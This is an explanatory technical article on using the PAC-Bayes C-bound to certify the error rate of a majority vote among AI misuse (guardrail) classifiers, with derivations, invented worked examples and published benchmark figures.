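# Certifying an ensemble of misuse classifiers with the PAC-Bayes C-bound

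## What would it mean to certify a set of misuse classifiers?

The C-bound is a theorem that puts an upper limit on how often a majority vote among classifiers is wrong, using only how often the classifiers err on average and how often they disagree with one another. *Learning Stochastic Majority Votes by Minimizing a PAC-Bayes Generalization Bound* (2021) traces the result to Leo Breiman's 2001 paper on random forests, which classify by a vote among many decision trees. *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (Germain, Lacasse and colleagues, 2015) developed it at length within PAC-Bayes theory, a branch of statistical learning theory that derives guarantees for weighted combinations of classifiers.

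A misuse classifier is a model that labels a prompt, a response or a whole exchange with an AI system as misuse or benign. Developers often run more than one. Certifying such a set would mean stating an upper limit on its error rate and the conditions under which that limit holds, so that someone who did not build the system could rely on it. The C-bound is a natural candidate because it applies to classifiers that are imperfect and not independent of each other, as real classifiers are.

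### What misuse classifiers do and how often they err

The industry usually calls a misuse classifier a guardrail model or guard model. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* describes it as a classifier whose only job is to decide whether a piece of content is safe and, if not, which policy it breaks. Some products screen the user's prompt before it reaches the main model, some screen the model's response before it reaches the user, and some do both. The classifier can fail by passing misuse (a miss) or by flagging benign use (a false alarm).

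Several families of misuse classifiers are in wide use. *Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) credits Meta's Llama Guard with pioneering the approach of fine-tuning a language model to sort prompts and responses by a list of hazards. Google's ShieldGemma is a similar classifier built on the Gemma models. IBM's Granite Guardian also checks for social bias, jailbreaking and answers that stray from their source documents. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard covers 119 languages and grades content as safe, controversial or unsafe. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are trained using a written set of rules about allowed and forbidden content. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) counts them among the state of the art.

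A model that grades content as safe, controversial or unsafe can vote only once the developer decides whether controversial counts as unsafe (a strict reading) or safe (a loose one). *OpenGuardrails* (2025) tests both readings on Qwen3Guard's 4-billion-parameter model and reports F1 scores, which combine the share of misuse caught with the share of flags that are correct. The loose reading scores higher on the ToxicChat benchmark (82.8 against 69.5), while the strict one scores higher on the Aegis benchmark (90.8 against 76.3). For the purpose of a certificate, the two readings are different classifiers, so the developer has to choose one before the test.

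No single classifier is right nearly all the time. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, ran ten public guard models on 1,445 prompts, 935 of which called for refusal. Accuracy ranged from 38.0% to 85.3%. The most accurate model, Qwen3Guard-8B, still missed 18.0% of the harmful prompts and flagged 8.8% of the benign ones. A model family can also be too permissive in one test and too strict in another. In Young's test, ShieldGemma-9B passed 95.9% of benign prompts but caught only 32.2% of harmful ones. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark that compares 18 guard models on prompts, reasoning traces and final responses, found that the ShieldGemma series caught a large share of unsafe content but also wrongly flagged a lot of safe content.

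Classifiers miss some harmful requests because they lack specialist knowledge. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset valuations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction of an asset's value to allow for risk, so the request is for help with misrepresentation. A general-purpose classifier may well not flag it.

### Why developers combine classifiers, and how a vote works

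Combining misuse classifiers helps only if they fail on different inputs, so that one can catch a prompt another misses. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) note that security guides routinely recommend stacking safeguards, but report finding no earlier work that measured whether any pair of safeguards meets this condition.

Two results from combining detectors are encouraging. Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht (2026), in *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026*, entered a contest on detecting harmful German tweets with a plain majority vote of nine fine-tuned language models per task, and came first on all four tasks. They attribute this to the voters erring on different tweets, but their own figures only partly fit that explanation. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the nine voters scored 0.825 on one task and 0.142 on another, and the vote won both.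 Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*, combined three detectors through a small trained network instead of a vote. This raised the average F1 score from 86.7, for the best single detector, to 87.7, a small but real gain. Combining detectors built on different model families tended to help more than combining detectors from the same family.

A vote can do worse than its best member, as Young's data show. At least seven of the ten models failed on the same 291 prompts, so an equal vote among the ten would have been wrong on at least 20.1% of the test, while the best model alone was wrong on 14.7%.

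In this invented example, three classifiers, A, B and C, label ten prompts, four of which are misuse. The classifiers are the *voters*, and each has a third of the weight. Wrong labels are in bold.

| Prompt | Truth | A | B | C | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | misuse | misuse | misuse | misuse | misuse |
| 2 | misuse | **benign** | **benign** | misuse | **benign** |
| 3 | misuse | misuse | misuse | **benign** | misuse |
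| 4 | misuse | misuse | misuse | misuse | misuse |
| 5 | benign | **misuse** | benign | benign | benign |
| 6 | benign | benign | benign | benign | benign |
| 7 | benign | benign | **misuse** | benign | benign |
| 8 | benign | benign | benign | benign | benign |
| 9 | benign | benign | benign | **misuse** | benign |
| 10 | benign | benign | benign | benign | benign |

The *majority vote* outputs the label that carries more than half of the total weight. Its *vote error* is the probability that it is wrong on a random example. If examples were drawn uniformly from these ten prompts, the vote error would be 1 in 10, because prompt 2 is the only one that two voters misclassify.

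The *average voter error*, R, is the weighted average of the individual error rates. Each voter is wrong twice in ten, so R = 0.20. (The mathematical papers call this the Gibbs risk, and the vote error the Bayes risk.)

*Disagreement*, d, is the probability that two voters, drawn at random by weight, give different labels to a random example. The same voter can be drawn twice, which happens a third of the time here and never produces a disagreement. A and B differ on two prompts, A and C differ on four, and B and C differ on four. Two different voters therefore disagree on a third of the prompts on average, and since the draw picks different voters two thirds of the time, d is two thirds of one third, or 0.22.

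*Joint error*, e, is the probability that two voters drawn in the same way are both wrong on the same example. It is 0.09. R always equals e plus half of d.

Now suppose B had been right on prompt 2 and wrong on prompt 4. B's accuracy and the voters' average accuracy would stay the same. But no two voters would be wrong on the same prompt, so disagreement would rise to 0.27 and the vote error would drop to zero. Because the classifiers' individual accuracies are the same in both cases, any useful limit on the vote error has to take disagreement or joint error into account.

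### From a test score to a certificate

A certificate is a claim about examples nobody has seen yet, whereas a test score measures how many examples in a particular set a classifier got right. The certificate consists of a limit, a confidence level, a distribution and a list of assumptions.

A classifier that makes 50 errors on 1,000 test exchanges has a test error rate of 5%. Hoeffding's inequality, a textbook result on averages, turns this rate into a certificate that, with 95% confidence, the classifier errs on at most 8.9% of exchanges from the product's traffic. This requires that the 1,000 exchanges were drawn independently from that traffic, were labeled correctly, and played no part in building the classifier. The extra 3.9 points allow for the possibility that the sample happened to contain unusually few errors. The confidence level describes the procedure, meaning that if many developers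 followed it, each with a fresh sample, at most one in twenty would get a limit below the true error rate.

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". "Approximately correct" means that the classifier's error rate is below a stated limit, and "probably" is there because the sample could have been misleading. "Bayes" refers to the weights. A developer fixes one set of weights before seeing the data and may switch to another afterwards, but switching generally makes the limit looser.

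Published scores for guard models usually lack the third part, the distribution. Young's 95% interval for the best model's accuracy, 83.4% to 87.1%, looks much like a certificate, but the prompts came from five sources in proportions that Young chose, and no product's users send that mixture. The choice of prompts can change a score greatly. In *OpenGuardrails*, Llama Guard 4 scores 98.0 on one English benchmark and 51.3 on another, so a limit that holds for one of those populations of prompts is of very little use for the other.

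The sampling assumption is usually called *i.i.d.*, short for independent and identically distributed. An example is a tester who repeatedly draws a ball from an urn, notes its colour, puts it back and stirs. The draws are identically distributed because the urn's contents never change, and independent because no draw affects another. For a misuse classifier, the urn corresponds to the stream of exchanges that the system will face after the test.

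### The C-bound and two kinds of independence

In one line, the C-bound is

vote error ≤ 1 − (1 − 2R)² / (1 − 2d), valid when R is below one half.

The limit falls when the voters become more accurate or when they disagree more at the same accuracy. In the table, R = 0.20 and d = 0.22 give a limit of 0.35. The true vote error is 0.10, so the limit is correct but rather loose. It is loose because it has to cover every set of voters with the same R and d, and the proof uses only the mean and variance of the vote's lead on a random example.

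The formula uses the true values of R and d over the whole distribution, which are unknown. A certificate replaces them with cautious estimates from a *certification sample*, a set of labelled examples not used to build the voters. This caution can loosen the bound enough to cancel its benefit. *Self-Bounding Majority Vote Learning Algorithms* (2021) warns that methods which minimise the C-bound on their training data alone can produce vacuous guarantees, meaning limits too high to rule out anything of interest.

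The word "independent" now has two possible objects, voters and examples, and the theorem treats them very differently.

Germain and colleagues prove the C-bound for any set of voters, any weights and any distribution of examples, so the voters need not be independent. Many other voting formulas do require independence. *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models* (2025), for instance, bounds the chance that a majority of models produce harmful output by assuming that each one fails independently with the same probability. For 25 voters with an error rate of 20%, that formula gives a limit of 1.1%. But if the 25 are copies of a single classifier, they all fail together and the true vote error is 20%. The C-bound gives 64% for the copies, which is valid but too loose to be useful. For 25 voters that are independent, it gives 6.6%, which is looser than 1.1% because the C-bound does not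 assume independence.

Certification examples have to be independent and come from the distribution the system will face. Suppose a team writes 20 attack prompts and paraphrases each one 50 times, producing 1,000 examples. If the classifiers treat all paraphrases of a prompt alike, the test holds only 20 independent pieces of evidence, and the allowance for bad luck in the Hoeffding calculation should be about 27 percentage points instead of 3.9.

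When voters share their mistakes, they disagree less, so the measured d falls and the limit rises automatically. But the developer can't tell from R or d whether the examples depend on each other or come from the wrong population, and the calculation gives the same limit with the same stated confidence either way.

### A proposal without a precedent

Nobody appears to have published a C-bound certificate for an ensemble of misuse classifiers, so this application is a proposal. The worked examples with invented numbers are illustrations, not measurements of a real system.

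The nearest published work tries to certify single classifiers rather than a set. Kezins and colleagues trained three toxicity classifiers, drew a box around the internal representations of 10,000 known toxic texts, and checked whether each classifier would flag every point in the box. All three failed. The practical significance is uncertain, because the method cannot turn a failing point back into text, and perhaps no prompt that a person could type would land there. The method also gives no error rate for real traffic.

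*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves that a committee's majority vote stays the same under every small change to a given input if most members agree on the verdict and would each keep it under those changes. This guarantee applies to one input at a time, whereas the C-bound limits the average error over a whole distribution. A vote can therefore meet a 1% limit while failing every time on a kind of misuse that makes up 0.5% of traffic.

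## How does the bound follow from accuracy and disagreement?

The proof of the C-bound summarizes the voters' behaviour on each example as one number, the margin. The average voter error determines the margin's mean, and disagreement then determines its spread. Given this mean and spread, a standard inequality limits how often the margin can be zero or negative, which is when the vote is wrong.

### The margin and its two averages

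On a given example, let W be the total weight of the voters that are wrong. The *margin*, M, is the weight of the voters that are right minus the weight of those that are wrong, so M = 1 − 2W. It is 1 when every voter is right and −1 when every voter is wrong. Germain and colleagues count a tie (M = 0) as an error, which gives

vote error = probability that M ≤ 0.

In the ten-prompt example, where A, B and C each have a third of the weight, all three voters are right on five prompts, so M = 1 there. Exactly one voter is wrong on each of four other prompts (M = 1/3), and two are wrong on prompt 2 (M = −1/3).

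A voter drawn by weight is wrong on a random example with probability R, so the mean of W over all examples is R. The mean of M is therefore 1 − 2R, or 0.6 in the ten-prompt example.

On a single example, two voters drawn by weight disagree when one is right and the other is wrong, which has probability 2W(1 − W) = (1 − M²)/2. Averaging over examples gives d = (1 − mean of M²)/2, so the mean of M², called the second moment of M, is 1 − 2d. In the ten-prompt example it is 0.56.

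Changing which label is correct flips the sign of M but does not change M². Disagreement depends only on M², so a developer can measure it on unlabelled traffic, whereas measuring R requires labels.

### The factor-two bound

The oldest limit on the vote error uses only the mean. Markov's inequality states that a quantity that is never negative, with mean m, reaches a level a with probability at most m/a. W is never negative, its mean is R, and the vote can be wrong only if W is at least one half. Hence

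vote error ≤ 2R.

The vote errs on an example only if classifiers holding at least half of the weight are wrong on it. If the wrong weight averages 20% over all examples, it can reach one half on at most 40% of them. Wu, Masegosa and colleagues (2021) write in *Chebyshev-Cantelli PAC-Bayes-Bennett Inequality for the Weighted Majority Vote* that this result is so old that Langford and Shawe-Taylor called it "the folk theorem".

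The factor-two bound can be far above the vote's true error because it does not depend on how the voters' errors are spread over the examples. Suppose that on every example, voters holding exactly 49% of the weight are wrong. The vote is then never wrong, but R is 0.49 and the bound is 0.98. Germain and colleagues use such a case to argue that a useful bound has to compare the voters with one another.

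### Adding the spread

Wu and colleagues found a short derivation of the C-bound that uses only elementary algebra. For any number μ below one half, the ratio (W − μ)² / (½ − μ)² is never negative, and it is at least 1 whenever W is at least one half. Its average over all examples is therefore at least the vote error.

To compute that average, one needs the mean of W². Two voters drawn by weight are both wrong on an example with probability W², so the mean of W² is the joint error, e. This gives

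vote error ≤ (e − 2μR + μ²) / (½ − μ)².

Setting μ = 0 gives the limit 4e, which *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote* (Masegosa, Lorenzen and colleagues, 2020) proposed as a bound in its own right. Choosing μ to minimize the right-hand side instead gives μ = R − (e − R²)/(½ − R), and substituting this value gives the C-bound. This requires R < ½, because otherwise the formula does not give a μ below ½.

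In the ten-prompt example, the best μ is 0.04, which lowers the limit only from 0.356 to 0.352. The gain is larger when the voters disagree more.

Most papers derive the same result from Cantelli's inequality, also known as the one-sided Chebyshev inequality. By this inequality, a quantity with variance V falls a or more below its mean with probability at most V/(V + a²). The mean of M is 1 − 2R, so the vote is wrong exactly when M falls at least 1 − 2R below its mean. With a = 1 − 2R, the denominator V + a² is the variance of M plus its squared mean, which equals the second moment, the mean of M². The bound is therefore the variance of M divided by its second moment.

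Germain and colleagues write the C-bound in three equivalent ways:

- (variance of M) / (mean of M²)
- 1 − (mean of M)² / (mean of M²)
- 1 − (1 − 2R)² / (1 − 2d)

The variance form of the C-bound shows that the bound is zero when the margin is positive and the same on every example. If classifiers with 49% of the total weight are wrong on each example, the margin is always 0.02 and its variance is zero, so the C-bound correctly gives a vote error of zero.

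The version with the squared mean shows that the limit never exceeds 1 and that the size of the margins does not matter by itself. If every margin shrank by half, the numerator and the denominator would both shrink to a quarter, and the limit would stay the same. A vote that wins narrowly therefore gets as low a limit as one that wins widely if their margins are equally consistent relative to their size.

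A developer would use the version with R and d, because a test can estimate both R, an average over voters, and d, an average over pairs of voters.

### Where disagreement comes from

When two voters label the same example, either both are wrong, both are right, or they disagree. The probability that both are right is the *joint success*, s. The three probabilities cover every case, so

e + s + d = 1.

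When two voters disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, so R = e + d/2. More disagreement means less joint error, less joint success or both. The voters become more accurate if disagreement replaces joint error and less accurate if it replaces joint success.

Two changes to the ten-prompt example both raise disagreement d to 0.27 but move the C-bound in opposite directions. The first moves B's error from prompt 2 to prompt 4, as before. R stays the same, joint error and joint success each fall by 0.02, and the C-bound falls from 0.35 to 0.23. The second leaves B's errors where they were and adds an error by A on prompt 6. Joint success falls by 0.06, joint error rises by 0.01, R rises to 0.23, and the C-bound rises to 0.39. A developer who looked only at d could not tell the improvement from the deterioration.

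There is also a ceiling on disagreement. The variance of M, which is (1 − 2d) − (1 − 2R)², cannot be negative, and rearranging this gives

d ≤ 2R(1 − R).

At R = 0.20, the maximum disagreement is 0.32. Voters reach it only if the same share of the weight is wrong on every example. For instance, five equally weighted voters that each err on a different fifth of the examples would reach it, and their vote would never be wrong. The maximum falls as the voters become more accurate.

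### Which limit is smallest

The factor-two bound, 4e and the C-bound all hold whenever R is below one half, so a developer may use whichever is smallest. The C-bound is never larger than 4e, because the formula of Wu and colleagues gives 4e at μ = 0 and the C-bound at the μ that minimizes it.

The comparison with 2R depends on whether the voters disagree more often than they err. Because R = e + d/2, 4e equals 4R − 2d, which is at most 2R exactly when R ≤ d. The C-bound is at most 2R under the same condition. *Self-Bounding Majority Vote Learning Algorithms* combines these comparisons in one theorem:

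- if R ≤ d, then C-bound ≤ 4e ≤ 2R
- otherwise, 2R ≤ C-bound ≤ 4e

When R equals d, all three limits are the same. The table applies them to six invented sets of voters.

| Voters | R | d | 2R | 4e | C-bound | True vote error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C on the ten prompts | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| B wrong on prompt 4 instead of prompt 2 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0 |
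| A also wrong on prompt 6 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| Five voters whose errors never overlap | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 independent voters | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.07 | below 0.001 |
| 25 copies of one voter | 0.20 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.20 |

The copies never disagree, so they are the worst case for the bounds that use disagreement, and 4e is twice the factor-two bound. In the row for independent voters, the C-bound is much lower than 4e. Masegosa and colleagues explain that, as the number of independent voters grows, 4e approaches 4R² (0.16 here) while the C-bound approaches zero. They still prefer 4e in practice because the C-bound's denominator contains quantities that are hard to estimate precisely from a sample.

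Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026), in *On the Disintegration of the Stochastic Majority Vote*, restate the same ordering and suggest minimising the C-bound when R ≤ d. They also point out that all three limits bound a substitute for the vote error, which is computed from the voters singly or in pairs and can be much larger than the vote error itself. In the row for 25 independent voters, for example, even the best of the three limits is more than a hundred times the true value.

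### Why two averages cannot give a better limit

It is natural to ask whether a cleverer proof could close that gap. If R ≤ d and the developer knows only R and d, the answer is no. Germain and colleagues prove this by constructing a margin that has the required mean and second moment and for which the vote error equals the C-bound. The margin takes only two values:

- M = 0, with probability equal to the C-bound
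- M = (1 − 2d)/(1 − 2R), with the remaining probability

For the R and d of the ten-prompt example, this margin would be 0 on 35% of examples and 0.93 on the other 65%, which gives the required mean of 0.6 and second moment of 0.56. The vote ties when the margin is 0, and ties count as errors, so the vote's error rate is 35%. Any limit below 0.35 that used only R and d would be false for such a vote.

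The C-bound is the best possible limit only when R ≤ d, because a margin cannot exceed 1. If R were larger than d, the margin's upper value, (1 − 2d)/(1 − 2R), would be above 1, which no set of voters could produce. In that case, the bound 2R is smaller than the C-bound.

The result covers only what can be inferred from R and d, and a particular ensemble may have a much lower error than the bound. For example, A, B and C could not produce the two-valued margin, because three equally weighted voters never tie. To certify a lower error for such an ensemble, a developer would need more information, such as the number of voters, how often three of them err together, or the errors of the vote itself.

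### Where independence enters, and where it does not

The proof does not assume that the voters are independent. The formulas for the mean of M and the mean of M² come from drawing voters by weight on one example at a time, and they hold no matter how the voters' errors overlap. The inequality then applies to M as a single quantity.

The proof uses the true values of R and d, so it does not require independent examples either. The examples must be independent when a developer estimates R and d from a certification sample.

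Independence of the voters matters for a corollary, which describes how fast the limit falls as the ensemble grows. Give n voters equal weight. The margin is then the average of n terms, each equal to 1 if the voter is right and −1 if it is wrong. Each term has a variance of at most 1. If the voters are independent, the variance of their average is at most 1/n. Dividing by the second moment, 1 − 2d, gives a limit of 1/(n(1 − 2d)). The ceiling on disagreement implies that 1 − 2d is at least (1 − 2R)², so

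vote error ≤ 1 / (n(1 − 2R)²).

For 25 independent voters with an error rate of 20%, this gives a bound of 0.11, which is looser than the C-bound's 0.07 but doesn't require measuring disagreement. The corollary also applies to voters that are barely better than chance. At an error rate of 45%, 1,000 independent voters have a vote error of at most 0.10, and 10,000 have at most 0.01.

The argument requires only that the errors of different voters have no positive covariance on average, which is a weaker condition than full independence. It means that, on average, one voter's error does not make another's more likely. If the average covariance stays positive as the developer adds voters, the variance of the margin does not shrink to zero. A developer who applied the corollary to classifiers that fail together would therefore get the wrong limit, whereas the C-bound with the true R and d would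 remain correct.

The argument also extends to more than two labels. *On the Generalization of the C-Bound to Structured Output Ensemble Methods* (Laviolette, Morvant and colleagues, 2015) defines the margin as the total weight of votes for the correct label minus the largest total for any incorrect label. The same proof then bounds the ensemble's error using the mean and second moment of this margin. A developer whose classifiers grade content as safe, controversial or unsafe could therefore keep all three labels, although the simple formula in R and d no longer applies.

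### From random forests to the C-bound

The idea of limiting a vote's error through the mean and variance of its margin predates the C-bound's name. Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, built on an analysis by Amit and Geman, who had used many small decision trees to recognise handwritten characters. Breiman called the mean margin the *strength* of the forest, written s in his paper (not the joint success above). Chebyshev's ordinary, two-sided inequality gives an error of at most the variance of the margin divided by s². Breiman then showed that the variance is at most ρ̄(1 − s²), where ρ̄ is the average correlation between trees, and obtained

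error ≤ ρ̄(1 − s²) / s².

He expected this bound to be loose and offered it mainly as a guide to design. It shows that a forest improves when its trees become stronger or less correlated, and that ρ̄/s² measures the balance between the two.

Lacasse, Laviolette and colleagues (2006), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for the Risk of the Majority Vote*, replaced the two-sided inequality with the one-sided one. The two-sided version also allows for margins far above the mean, which are harmless here. If the two-sided limit is v, the one-sided limit is v/(1 + v). The reduction grows with v. A limit of 0.05 falls only to 0.048, but in the ten-prompt example Breiman's bound is 0.54 and the C-bound is 0.35. As R approaches one half, Breiman's bound can grow indefinitely, whereas the C-bound never exceeds 1.

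Lacasse and colleagues also connected the variance to joint error and disagreement, and derived the first PAC-Bayes guarantees for the resulting bound. They wrote the bound in terms of W, the total weight of the voters that are wrong. In 2015, Germain and colleagues restated it in terms of the margin, which they considered more natural, and added a proof of when it is the best possible limit.

### How closely the bound follows the error of real votes

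A valid bound may not reliably show which of two votes is better. Germain and colleagues tested this with AdaBoost, which builds a weighted vote by adding one simple classifier at a time and concentrating each new one on the examples the earlier ones got wrong. They used decision stumps as the classifiers, each of which compares one input feature with a threshold.

In one experiment, AdaBoost ran for 100 rounds on the training half of each of several standard data sets. After every fifth round, the vote error, R, d, the variance of the margin and the C-bound were computed on the test half. The vote error was almost always lower than R, but it had no clear correlation with R, d or the variance. It had a strong, almost linear relation to the C-bound. This fits the derivation, in which neither accuracy nor disagreement alone determines the bound.

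A second experiment used the C-bound to decide when AdaBoost should stop. On 17 data sets, with at most 400 training examples each, the researchers ran 1,000 rounds and kept the vote with the lowest C-bound on the training data. They compared its test error with the results of four other rules: keeping the vote with the lowest training error, holding back 10% of the training data to choose the vote, five-fold cross-validation, and simply running all 1,000 rounds. (Five-fold cross-validation trains five times, each time testing on a different fifth of the data.)

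| Alternative rule | Estimated probability that the C-bound rule is better | p-value of a sign test |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest training error | 91% | 0.05 |
| Held-back 10% | 86% | 0.23 |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 57% | 0.60 |
| All 1,000 rounds | 90% | 0.02 |

The evidence is fairly good that the C-bound is a better stopping rule than the training error or a fixed 1,000 rounds. Its advantage over held-back data could easily be chance, and it performed about as well as cross-validation while needing less computation. Results varied by data set. In classifying mushrooms as edible or poisonous, the C-bound rule had a test error of 1.0%, against 2.4% for cross-validation. In identifying types of glass, it had a test error of 25.2%, against 19.6% for running all 1,000 rounds.

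Both experiments used the C-bound as an indicator, with no allowance for sampling error, so neither produced a certificate. The voters were decision stumps, which are weak classifiers, and AdaBoost selected them to correct one another's mistakes. Misuse classifiers are individually much stronger, and nobody selects them in this way, so the almost linear relation may not hold for them.

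## How much disagreement do accurate classifiers need?

Accurate classifiers can disagree only rarely. If every voter errs on 2% of examples, their disagreement d cannot exceed 2R(1 − R), or 3.9%. The C-bound falls below the factor-two bound only when d exceeds 2.0%, and below the average voter's error rate only when d exceeds 3.0%. A simple model of the ensemble can be used to derive these figures and the number of voters needed to reach them. The worked examples use illustrative rather than measured error rates and correlations.

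### The effective number of voters

Suppose that n voters have equal weight and the same error rate, r, below one half. Each voter has an error indicator that equals 1 when the voter is wrong and 0 when it is right. The *error correlation*, φ, is the correlation between two voters' indicators, assumed to be the same for every pair. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the voters always fail together.

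W, the share of the weight that is wrong, is now the average of the n indicators. Each indicator has variance r(1 − r), and each pair has covariance φr(1 − r). Adding the n variances and the n(n − 1) covariances and dividing by n² gives

variance of W = r(1 − r) × (1 + (n − 1)φ) / n.

With independent errors, the variance would be r(1 − r)/n. The correlated voters therefore produce the same variance as a smaller number of independent ones, the *effective number of voters*:

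n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)φ).

Because M = 1 − 2W, the variance of the margin is 4r(1 − r)/n_eff.

Adding voters raises n_eff, but never above 1/φ. *Odds Law*, a 2026 paper on how groups of problem solvers become reliable, derives the same formula for n_eff and notes this limit. With φ = 0.4, five voters are equivalent to 1.9 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to 2.5.

In this model, disagreement is d = 2r(1 − r)(1 − 1/n_eff). An ensemble with n_eff = 2 reaches half of the upper limit of 2r(1 − r), and one with n_eff = 4 reaches three quarters.

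### Two thresholds

The C-bound is the variance of M divided by the variance plus the squared mean. With a mean of 1 − 2r, this becomes

C-bound = 4r(1 − r) / (4r(1 − r) + n_eff(1 − 2r)²).

The bound is below 2R, which here equals 2r, exactly when

n_eff > 2(1 − r)/(1 − 2r).

This factor-two threshold is the earlier condition that voters disagree more often than they err, rewritten in terms of n_eff. The bound is below r itself exactly when

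n_eff > 4(1 − r)²/(1 − 2r)².

This average-voter threshold is the square of the factor-two threshold. As r approaches zero, the factor-two threshold approaches 2 and the average-voter threshold approaches 4. Both rise with r. Since n_eff stays below 1/φ, each threshold also sets a maximum error correlation, above which adding voters cannot raise n_eff to the threshold.

| Error rate r | n_eff needed for C-bound < 2R | φ must be below | n_eff needed for C-bound < R | φ must be below |
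|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.02 | 0.495 | 4.08 | 0.245 |
| 2% | 2.04 | 0.490 | 4.17 | 0.240 |
| 5% | 2.11 | 0.474 | 4.46 | 0.224 |
| 10% | 2.25 | 0.444 | 5.06 | 0.198 |
| 20% | 2.67 | 0.375 | 7.11 | 0.141 |

So if φ is 0.25 or more, the C-bound never falls below the average voter's error rate, even with a million voters. The vote may well be more accurate than its members, but the C-bound cannot prove it, and the developer would get a lower certified error rate from one voter alone. Low correlation may be hard to obtain. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, cites earlier findings that language models' errors are strongly correlated.

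### What a few accurate voters can certify

The next table assumes voters with a 2% error rate and independent errors, the best case most developers could hope for. The factor-two bound is 4% in every row. Ties count as errors, as before.

| Voters | Disagreement d | C-bound | True vote error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7.8% | 2% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 0.12% |
| 4 | 2.9% | 2.1% | 0.23% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 1.7% | 0.008% |
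| 10 | 3.5% | 0.84% | 0.00007% |

An ensemble of three voters passes the factor-two threshold but not the average-voter threshold. An ensemble of four narrowly misses the average-voter threshold, and an ensemble of five passes it. Three voters would miss it even if their errors never overlapped. The vote would then never be wrong, but the C-bound would still be 2.6%.

The C-bound is about 23 times the true vote error for three voters, more than 200 times for five and more than 10,000 times for ten. The ratio grows because the bound falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, while the true error of independent voters falls exponentially. Three independent voters have a true error of 0.12%, but a developer would need 72 to bring the C-bound down to that level. The gap would be somewhat smaller for real voters, because their true error would be higher than the last column shows. Hauptvogel and Igel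 (2024) prove a similar exponential result in *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles*, but call its assumption of independent errors idealized and unrealistic.

### Why the bound is so loose

Part of the looseness comes from ignoring how many voters there are. For three equally weighted voters, Kim gives an exact accounting identity, which amounts to

vote error = 3D − 2F.

D is the probability that two different voters are both wrong, averaged over the three pairs, and F is the probability that all three are wrong. An example that exactly two voters get wrong adds one failing pair to 3D. An example that all three get wrong adds three pairs, and subtracting 2F reduces these to one.

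Suppose three classifiers each err on 2% of inputs (r = 2%) and their errors are uncorrelated (φ = 0). Any two of them then err together on 0.04% of inputs (D). The majority vote is wrong only when at least two classifiers are wrong, so its error is at most 3D, or 0.12%, however often all three err together (F). The C-bound gives an upper limit of 2.8% from the same pairwise information.

Counting pairs also helps when there are five voters. The vote fails only if at least three voters are wrong, so both voters are wrong in at least three of the ten pairs. The vote error is therefore at most 10D/3, or 0.13%, while the C-bound is 1.7%.

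The rest of the looseness comes from the rare examples on which many voters fail at once. Five voters with these values of R and d can have a vote error of 0.13% if, whenever more than one voter fails, exactly three do. If the errors are independent, the vote error is 0.008%. R and d are the same in both cases, so the C-bound is too.

The tail matters even more in large ensembles. Consider two invented streams of traffic, on which voters err independently once the difficulty of the example is given:

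- In stream A, 5% of examples are hard, and each voter errs on a hard example with probability 40%.
- In stream B, 1.7% of examples are very hard, with an error probability of 60%, and another 5% are fairly hard, with an error probability of 20%.

Voters make no errors on the remaining examples. In both streams r is 2% and φ is 0.39, and the C-bound approaches 3.2% as the number of voters grows. The vote error approaches zero in stream A, because a large majority of voters is right even on the hard examples. In stream B it approaches 1.7%, because most voters are wrong on every very hard example. *Odds Law* proves that, in general, the error of a large vote approaches the probability of drawing an example on which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

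Some models of correlated voters always include such situations. In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026), each voter errs when a normally distributed score falls below a cutoff, and the voters' scores are correlated. For voters with 98% accuracy and a correlation of 0.5 between scores, the paper's formula gives an error floor of 0.18%, however many voters are added.

Measurements of real ensembles suggest roughly where the vote error lies within the range that R and d allow. In *How many classifiers do we need?*, Kim, Theisen and colleagues (2024) define an ensemble's *polarization* as its vote error divided by its joint error, e. This ratio can range from 0 to 4, and the bound 4e assumes the maximum. In their tests on image classification, neural networks that fitted their training data perfectly usually had a polarization below 4/3. They conjecture that this holds generally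 for such networks when they are trained independently. If the same limit held for misuse classifiers, 4e would be at least three times the vote error. But a certificate cannot rest on a conjecture, and measuring the polarization requires measuring the vote error, which a developer could then certify directly.

### Trading accuracy for disagreement

Developers can often make classifiers differ more from one another by giving up some accuracy, for example by training each on a different part of the data. When r is small, the C-bound is approximately 4r/n_eff, so a change that doubles n_eff is worth making if it less than doubles the error rate. When r is larger, the limit is slightly less than a doubling.

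Suppose a developer can choose between five voters with a 2% error rate and φ = 0.4, and five voters with a 4% error rate and independent errors. The correlated voters have a C-bound of 4.2%, which is worse than their factor-two bound of 4%. The voters with independent errors have a lower C-bound, 3.5%, even though each errs twice as often.

The break-even error rate is the rate at which the less correlated voters would match the original five voters' C-bound of 4.2%. This rate depends on how far the correlation falls.

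| φ after the change | n_eff of five voters | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (no change) | 1.9 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.3% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 2.8% |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 3.5% |
| 0 | 5.0 | 4.8% |

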